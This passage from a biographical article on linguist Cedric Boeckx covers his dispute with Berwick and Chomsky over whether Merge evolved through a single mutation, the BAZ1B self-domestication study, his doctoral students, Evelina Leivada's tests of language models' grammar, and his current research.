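Boeckx kept Merge but rejected Chomsky's account of how it evolved. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), by Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick, argued that Merge alone explains why language is recent and has stayed stable. Berwick and Chomsky developed the argument in *Why Only Us* (2016). Merge yields unlimited sentences only if it can apply to its own output, and there seems to be no halfway stage for evolution to pass through. They inferred that Merge appeared in one step, probably through a single mutation in one person. They also thought there had been no time for a longer process, because signs of symbolic thought seemed to appear suddenly in Africa roughly 100,000 years ago, before modern humans left.

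In *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019), Boeckx and Pedro Tiago Martins, one of the interviewers at Porto, called this the "no half-Merge fallacy". They argued that a description of what the mind does can't reveal how many biological changes made it possible. Half-counting and half-walking on two legs are equally hard to imagine, but nobody concludes that counting and walking on two legs each came from one mutation. They knew of no new behaviour in any species that came from a single mutation. They added that archaeologists now doubt the sudden leap, since modern humans seem to have emerged from several African populations, and other human species made some of the artefacts once credited to ours.

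They also pointed out that Merge has two forms, which could have evolved at different times. External Merge joins separate units, such as "the" and "book". Internal Merge takes a unit from inside a structure and joins it again at the edge, which is how minimalists describe movement. Martins and Boeckx argued that the internal form needs more memory because it allows links between words to cross. In Swiss German, the word order of "we helped Hans paint the house" is "we Hans the house helped paint". "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" goes with "paint", so the two links cross.

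The same journal published a reply, Berwick and Chomsky's (2019) *All or nothing*, on the same day. Berwick and Chomsky agreed that it is a fallacy to infer the number of evolutionary steps from the formal simplicity of a trait, and said they had never questioned this. But they rejected the two-stage history. Merge, they argued, simply forms a set of two things. External Merge also requires the two to be separate, and internal Merge requires one to be inside the other, so a history that begins with these restricted forms is more complicated than one that begins with Merge. They also objected that the claim about memory came from a classification of grammars that deals with words in a fixed order, while Merge builds unordered sets. They added that even an ordinary question like "Where are you going?" uses internal Merge, though it has no crossing links.

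Berwick and Chomsky have the stronger argument about the two stages, although Martins and Boeckx had said they weren't claiming that Merge evolved in exactly two steps, only that formal reasoning allows more than one history. On the main question, Berwick and Chomsky's reply concedes much. If formal simplicity doesn't settle the number of biological steps, then Merge being the simplest operation to define is no reason to think it was the simplest to evolve. They also didn't address the archaeology. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) makes a related objection from within linguistics, that "Merge" only means "combine" and that its other supposed properties, such as unlimited recursion and movement, are separable.

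de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, turned to the claim about time. Boeckx was one of the four authors. For the sake of argument they accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and a breeding population of no more than about 15,000. They then separated two probabilities: that a helpful mutation occurs at all, and that it spreads to everyone once it has occurred.

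A mutation with a large benefit spreads more easily. By their formula, one that doubles a person's expected number of children has about a 49% chance of spreading to the whole population, compared with about 9% for one that adds a tenth. Neither figure rules out either theory, so the result depends on how often such mutations occur. Following earlier work in genetics, they assumed that the probability of a helpful mutation falls exponentially as its benefit *s* grows:

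*p*(*s*) = α*e*^(−α*s*)

Here *s* = 1 means twice as many children. Measurements from a virus suggested an α between 37 and 53, but they used 30, which makes mutations with large benefits more likely. Even so, the formula implies that about one helpful mutation in 20 has a benefit of 0.1 or more, and only about one in ten trillion has a benefit of 1 or more. When they simulated populations that collected mutations until the total benefit reached 1, this practically never happened in one step. It typically took a fairly small number of mutations, nearly always including at least one with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4.

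De Boer and colleagues acknowledged that the virus data are a weak basis for estimates about humans, but the gap is so large that a moderate error wouldn't close it. Two other assumptions matter more. They required Merge to double the number of children, but a single mutation with a 10 percent benefit would not be unusual in their model. They also assumed that each small mutation helps by itself, which anyone who believes that half of Merge is useless will deny. The paper therefore refutes the argument that there was time for only one mutation, but the argument about half-Merge has to be judged separately.

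Boeckx brought these criticisms together in a short book, *Reflections on Language Evolution: From Minimalism to Pluralism* (2021). He argues that the standard Chomskyan account of language evolution becomes less plausible as biologists learn more about what language depends on. He wants to replace it with many small hypotheses that researchers in different fields can test, each about one ingredient of the language faculty and its history.

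### BAZ1B and self-domestication

Boeckx had already begun to study one ingredient, self-domestication. This is the hypothesis that humans evolved tameness, along with changes in face and behaviour, much as domestic animals did, but without a breeder. Modern humans have shorter faces and smaller brow ridges than Neanderthals, and domestic mammals differ from their wild relatives in some similar ways. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* (2022) notes that the name is strictly a misnomer, because there was no deliberate selection.

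In 2014 Adam Wilkins and colleagues proposed a common cause for the changes in domestic animals. They suggested that selection for tameness slightly weakened neural crest cells, which move through the embryo and help form the face and other tissues, and that the other changes followed from this. Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues looked for evidence of this in humans in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region* (2019), a collaboration between Boeckx's group in Barcelona and Giuseppe Testa's in Milan.

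They used Williams syndrome, a rare condition in which people lack one copy of 28 neighbouring genes. People with the syndrome tend to be very friendly and have distinctive facial features. People with an extra copy of the same genes show roughly opposite traits. The team suspected one of the 28, BAZ1B, which helps control the activity of other genes.

They grew 11 lines of neural crest cells: four from people with Williams syndrome, three from people with the extra copy and four from people with neither. They also used cells from a patient whose missing stretch, unusually, did not include BAZ1B. They lowered the gene's activity by about 40% or 70% and compared the results with those from untreated cells, using 32 lines in all. In one test they left a gap in a layer of cells and watched it close. Lowering BAZ1B slowed the cells with the extra copy but sped up the Williams cells.

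The activity of 202 other genes rose and fell with that of BAZ1B, while the activity of another 246 moved in the opposite direction. The team compared these 448 genes with lists of genetic differences between modern humans and two extinct groups, Neanderthals and Denisovans. The clearest overlap was with genes whose control regions, the stretches of DNA that regulate their activity, had unusually many changes that nearly all living people share and the extinct groups lacked.

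Zanella and colleagues called this "the first empirical validation of the human self-domestication hypothesis". There is good evidence that BAZ1B affects cells that build the face, and that genes under its influence changed in modern humans. The evidence on tameness is much weaker, because tameness can't be measured in cultured cells, and faces might have changed for some other reason. The University of Barcelona's announcement, *First experimental genetic evidence of the human self-domestication hypothesis* (2019), went further and described the network of genes as absent from the Neanderthal genome. The study instead found changes in how modern humans regulate genes that Neanderthals also had. Boeckx's comment, which Technology Networks republished, emphasised the method, saying that cells from patients can help researchers study how humans have evolved since the split with Neanderthals.

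BAZ1B is unlikely to be the whole explanation even for the face. *A genome-wide screen for modifiers of transgene variegation* (2008) had found that mice with a mutated version of the gene have skulls resembling the head shape in Williams syndrome, but it also noted that evidence from patients missing different parts of the region suggests more than one gene is responsible. According to a Chinese-language news report by Alan Chiu, the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, who thinks that early humans did evolve to be less aggressive, warned against making too much of BAZ1B because many other genes could have been involved. Fitch, who had written the 2002 paper with Hauser and Chomsky, doubted the hypothesis itself because he was sceptical that what happened to humans resembles the domestication of animals.

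The connection with language is even more tentative. The genes that responded to BAZ1B included FOXP2, as well as ROBO1 and ROBO2, which help to wire the brain circuits some species use to learn sounds. The team left it to later research to determine what these genes do in people with Williams syndrome, who have an unusual profile of language abilities.

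## Doctoral students, Evelina Leivada and his present post

The BAZ1B study had 15 authors, including four of Boeckx's students: Alejandro Andirko, Pedro Tiago Martins, Thomas O'Rourke and Stefanie Sturm. According to his Academia Europaea biography, by June 2023 he had supervised or co-supervised 15 doctoral students and more than 40 master's and undergraduate theses.

### From Penobscot to ancient genomes

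The December 2022 curriculum vitae of Boeckx lists 13 finished doctoral theses (long titles shortened here):

| Year | Student | University | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Ju-Eun Lee | Harvard | *Ditransitive structures and the Anti-locality principle* |
| 2004 | Balkız Öztürk | Harvard | *Case, referentiality, and phrase structure* |
| 2006 | Takaomi Kato | Harvard | *Symmetries in coordination* |
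| 2006 | Conor Quinn | Harvard | *Referential-access dependency in Penobscot* |
| 2009 | Bridget Samuels | Harvard | *The structure of phonological theory* |
| 2015 | Evelina Leivada | Barcelona | *The nature and limits of variation across languages and pathologies* |
| 2017 | Saleh Alamri | Barcelona | *The contribution of the hippocampus to language processing* |
| 2017 | Gonzalo Castillo | Barcelona | *Domain-general perspectives on the neurocognitive specialization of language* |
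| 2019 | Rie Asano | Cologne | *Principled explanations in comparative biomusicology* |
| 2019 | Constantina Theofanopoulou | Barcelona | *Implications of oxytocin in speech* |
| 2020 | Pedro Tiago Martins | Barcelona | *Sound production learning across species* |
| 2021 | Alejandro Andirko | Barcelona | *Modern brains and bones* |
| 2021 | Thomas O'Rourke | Barcelona | *A role for the glutamate system in modern human language and cognition* |

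The first four theses are about grammar. Öztürk wrote on grammatical case, the subject of the later argument over Icelandic, and Quinn on Penobscot, an Algonquian language of Maine. Samuels wrote on phonology, the study of sound patterns, and finished in the year Boeckx left Harvard. His next student didn't finish until 2015. From 2017 on, every thesis is about the brain, other species, or abilities that language shares with the rest of the mind.

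Theofanopoulou worked on oxytocin, a hormone that affects birth and social bonding. In 2017 she, Boeckx and her other supervisor, Erich Jarvis, proposed that it plays a role in the social side of speech and of vocal learning, which is learning new sounds by imitation. This was difficult to test across species because biologists had given the same genes different names in different animals. In a paper included in the research group's own list of *Selected Publications* at the Universitat de Barcelona, Theofanopoulou and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing the genomes of 35 species from all the major vertebrate groups. They found that the genes for oxytocin and a related hormone, vasotocin, are next to each other and come from a duplication near the origin of vertebrates. They also traced six receptors for the two hormones back to a single ancestor, and proposed one set of names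 for all of them. These findings and names give biologists a sound basis for comparing species, but they are not evidence that oxytocin matters for speech.

In his thesis, subtitled *Beyond the vocal learning dichotomy*, Martins challenged the usual division of animals into vocal learners, such as parrots and songbirds, and all the rest. In a paper from the same year, *Vocal learning: Beyond the continuum*, he and Boeckx also found a simple scale inadequate. The thesis won two University of Barcelona prizes. Samuels co-supervised it, 11 years after finishing her own under Boeckx.

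O'Rourke studied glutamate, the main chemical that brain cells use to excite one another, and its possible role in domestication. He and Boeckx also joined a study that compared gene activity in 16 samples of prefrontal cortex from Lidia cattle, which are bred for fighting, and Wagyu cattle, which are bred for tameness. The sample was small, and the breeds differ in many ways besides temperament.

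Andirko's research bears most directly on the dispute with Berwick and Chomsky over a single mutation. He and his colleagues used published estimates of the ages of genetic variants to date changes that are common in modern humans but not in their extinct relatives. The ages fell into two clusters, and the period between 300,000 and 500,000 years ago stood out. Some mutations that affect the face were very early, while some linked to particular brain regions, such as the cerebellum, were much later. This supports Boeckx's view that modern humans emerged gradually. However, the dates don't show which changes mattered for language, so a defender of the single mutation could reply that one of them was decisive.

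At the end of 2022, two more students, Juan Moriano and Paula España Bonilla, were still working on their theses. Moriano had come from a biology and biotechnology programme at Salamanca. In a 2021 preprint, he and others tested genetic changes in bone cells, and their results suggest that modern humans and their extinct relatives differ in bone density.

### Leivada's thesis

Leivada had degrees in Mediterranean studies and English when she began her master's in Barcelona. Boeckx supervised her master's thesis in 2012 and then, with Joana Rosselló, her doctorate. She and Boeckx published their test of parameter hierarchies during her doctorate.

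Leivada (2015), in *The Nature and Limits of Variation across Languages and Pathologies*, asked whether languages differ from one another in the same respects as language disorders do. She compared the grammars of people with aphasia (loss of language, usually after brain damage), specific language impairment, Down syndrome, autism and schizophrenia. She also extended the 2013 analysis to two sets of data on noun phrases, covering more than 30 living languages and five ancient ones, and used a partly automatic program to trace how the parameters depend on each other.

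Leivada answered that both kinds of variation are confined to externalization, the part of the language faculty that turns sentence structure into speech or signs. Children with specific language impairment, for example, often leave off endings, as in "she walk home". In her account, they build the same structure as other children but differ in how they express it. Boeckx had made this claim about languages a year earlier in *Elementary Syntactic Structures*, and Leivada extended it to disorders.

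The claim is bold because it rules out any disorder that damages structure building itself. It is also hard to test, since researchers can only observe sentences that somebody has already expressed or tried to understand.

In her thesis, Leivada also sketched how a child might learn a grammar without parameters, a question the 2013 paper had left open. Her procedure starts at the beginning of acquisition and identifies the cues that guide the child at each step. In a 2022 paper, she and the neuroscientist Elliot Murphy argued that parametric models of acquisition are uncomputable and proposed a "biologically plausible alternative".

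After her doctorate Leivada held posts in Cyprus, Tromsø and Tarragona. Much of her research in those years was on people who speak two languages or dialects. She also continued the comparison of disorders, working with Maria Kambanaros and Boeckx's former co-editor Grohmann. Since January 2023 she has held an ICREA research professorship of her own at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, where Boeckx had his first Barcelona post. She became director of its Center for Theoretical Linguistics in December 2025, according to ICREA's *Leivada Evelina*.

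### Her tests of language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text by calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Linguists disagree about what such programs can teach them, and Mendívil-Giró (2026) describes the two camps in *Artificial Knowledge of Language*. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models are genuine theories of language, while Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull denied that they help explain the human capacity for language. Mendívil-Giró agrees with the second camp and thinks the programs model what people say and write, not the knowledge that lets them do so.

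Leivada is in the second camp too. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, she and Murphy published a short piece, *A model for learning strings is not a model of language learning*. She still thinks children don't need parameters, an innate list of choices, but she also thinks they don't learn as these programs do.

She published her first large test with Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther in 2023. The paper's title, listed in Leivada's curriculum vitae (2025), reports that the three models they tested had low accuracy, gave unstable answers and were biased towards answering yes. The bias matters because a program that accepts every sentence will be right about all the grammatical ones without knowing any grammar.

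Hu and colleagues challenged this study in the same journal. In their 2024 reply, Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that applying different standards to people and to language models makes the models look better than they are. It isn't obvious what the same standard would be. Researchers can ask either a person or a program whether a sentence is grammatical, but they can also compare the probabilities the program assigns to a good sentence and a bad one, which they can't do with a person. In a 2025 preprint, Leivada and seven colleagues concluded that these probabilities can't distinguish possible languages from impossible ones, meaning languages with rules that no human language has, such as forming a question by reversing all the words.

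Another study from 2024 compared 400 people with seven language models on understanding short texts. The university's announcement, *Tu asistente virtual favorito te responde, ¿pero realmente te entiende?* (UABDivulga, 2025), presents it as a test of whether virtual assistants really understand their users. The study's title reports that the models were insensitive to "underlying meaning". Leivada's summary in the Catalan version of the announcement is that apparently good performance can hide flaws inherent in the method, and that intelligence and reasoning cannot emerge as a by-product of statistical inference. Her second claim goes beyond the evidence, because a test of seven models can't show that every later model will lack what those seven lack.

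In October 2023 Leivada, Dentella and Murphy released a preprint of *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, which became a chapter in Mendívil-Giró's book. The chapter includes a test of ChatGPT from that month on attraction errors, in which a verb agrees with the nearest noun instead of its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are missing". ChatGPT didn't detect these errors consistently and made some itself. In the 2026 version they add that newer models got the example right in July 2025, and refer readers to harder tests in a 2025 paper in *Biolinguistics*, the journal Boeckx co-founded. In that paper Murphy, Leivada and others concluded that ChatGPT does not represent fundamental principles of linguistic structure.

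Setting harder tests is reasonable once a program passes the easy ones, but every pass makes it less likely that the earlier failure was inherent in the method. Leivada has studied how well speakers of Italian varieties spot attraction errors. People miss these errors too, so programs should be compared with real speakers rather than a perfect one.

In a later paper, from July 2025, Leivada, Dentella and Günther reported that larger models do better than smaller ones, though still not as well as people. Another, from March 2026, used a version of the wug test, in which a psychologist shows a child an invented animal called a wug, then shows two of them and waits for the child to say "wugs". According to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Evelina Leivada* page, the main finding was that the number of people who speak a language predicts a model's accuracy better than the complexity of the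 language's grammar does. A likely reason is that widely spoken languages supply more text to learn from. Children learning a small language don't have this handicap, so the result identifies a difference in how people and programs learn, which is more informative than another list of errors. However, the study was already a preprint in 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Leivada co-wrote a 2025 preprint, with about 40 authors, reporting that language models were more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. She remains as critical as before of how the models handle grammar. In 2026 she, Murphy, Paolo Morosi and Andrew Nevins, Boeckx's former collaborator at Harvard, argued that language models don't capture formal linguistic structure and hinder research on the brain.

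Leivada and her co-authors drew the conclusions in these studies. Boeckx did not co-author any of them or contribute to Mendívil-Giró's book.

### Boeckx's present work

Boeckx still holds his ICREA professorship at the University of Barcelona, where he belongs to the general linguistics section and leads the Cognitive Biology of Language research group. He has been a member of the university's Institute of Complex Systems since 2017 and of its Institute of Neurosciences since 2022. The Academia Europaea elected him to its linguistic studies section in 2023.

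According to his department's page, he taught one course in 2025–26, on applying linguistic concepts in other disciplines. He has taught the course, part of the master's programme in cognitive science and language, since 2013. On the research group's website he says he aims to build "linking hypotheses" between the human mind, the brain and the genome, and he invites new students to write to him.

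His position on evolution has stayed close to that of his 2021 book. Boeckx (2023), in *What made us "hunter-gatherers of words"*, compares language with the elephant's trunk, the giraffe's neck and the echolocation of bats. Each is the animal's most striking trait, but that doesn't mean it appeared without antecedents. He suggests, against Berwick and Chomsky, that the same may be true of language.

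The newest publications on his ICREA profile, from 2025, include *The Oxford Handbook of Approaches to Language Evolution*, which he edited with Limor Raviv. He sat on the committee for her 2020 doctoral thesis at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, which was about how social pressures shape grammar, a subject far from his own training. Boeckx has credited Raviv with making him appreciate the variety of approaches in the language sciences.

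He also published a two-page article, *Language: A special cognitive gadget*. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses "cognitive gadget" for a way of thinking that people learn from their culture, much as they learn to read, rather than inherit genetically. Her idea is hard to reconcile with the universal grammar that Boeckx learned as a student. In another 2025 paper, he, Marlen Frölich and Claudio Tennie discussed how great apes' communication depends on the balance between trying new behaviour and relying on what already works. He has continued to write with Testa, his collaborator on the BAZ1B study, about the evolutionary background of human medical conditions.

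In December 2022 Boeckx had another book, *The Descent of Language*, under contract with Cambridge University Press. ICREA's *Boeckx, Cedric* page does not mention it, and the most recent book listed there that he wrote himself is still *Reflections on Language Evolution*.
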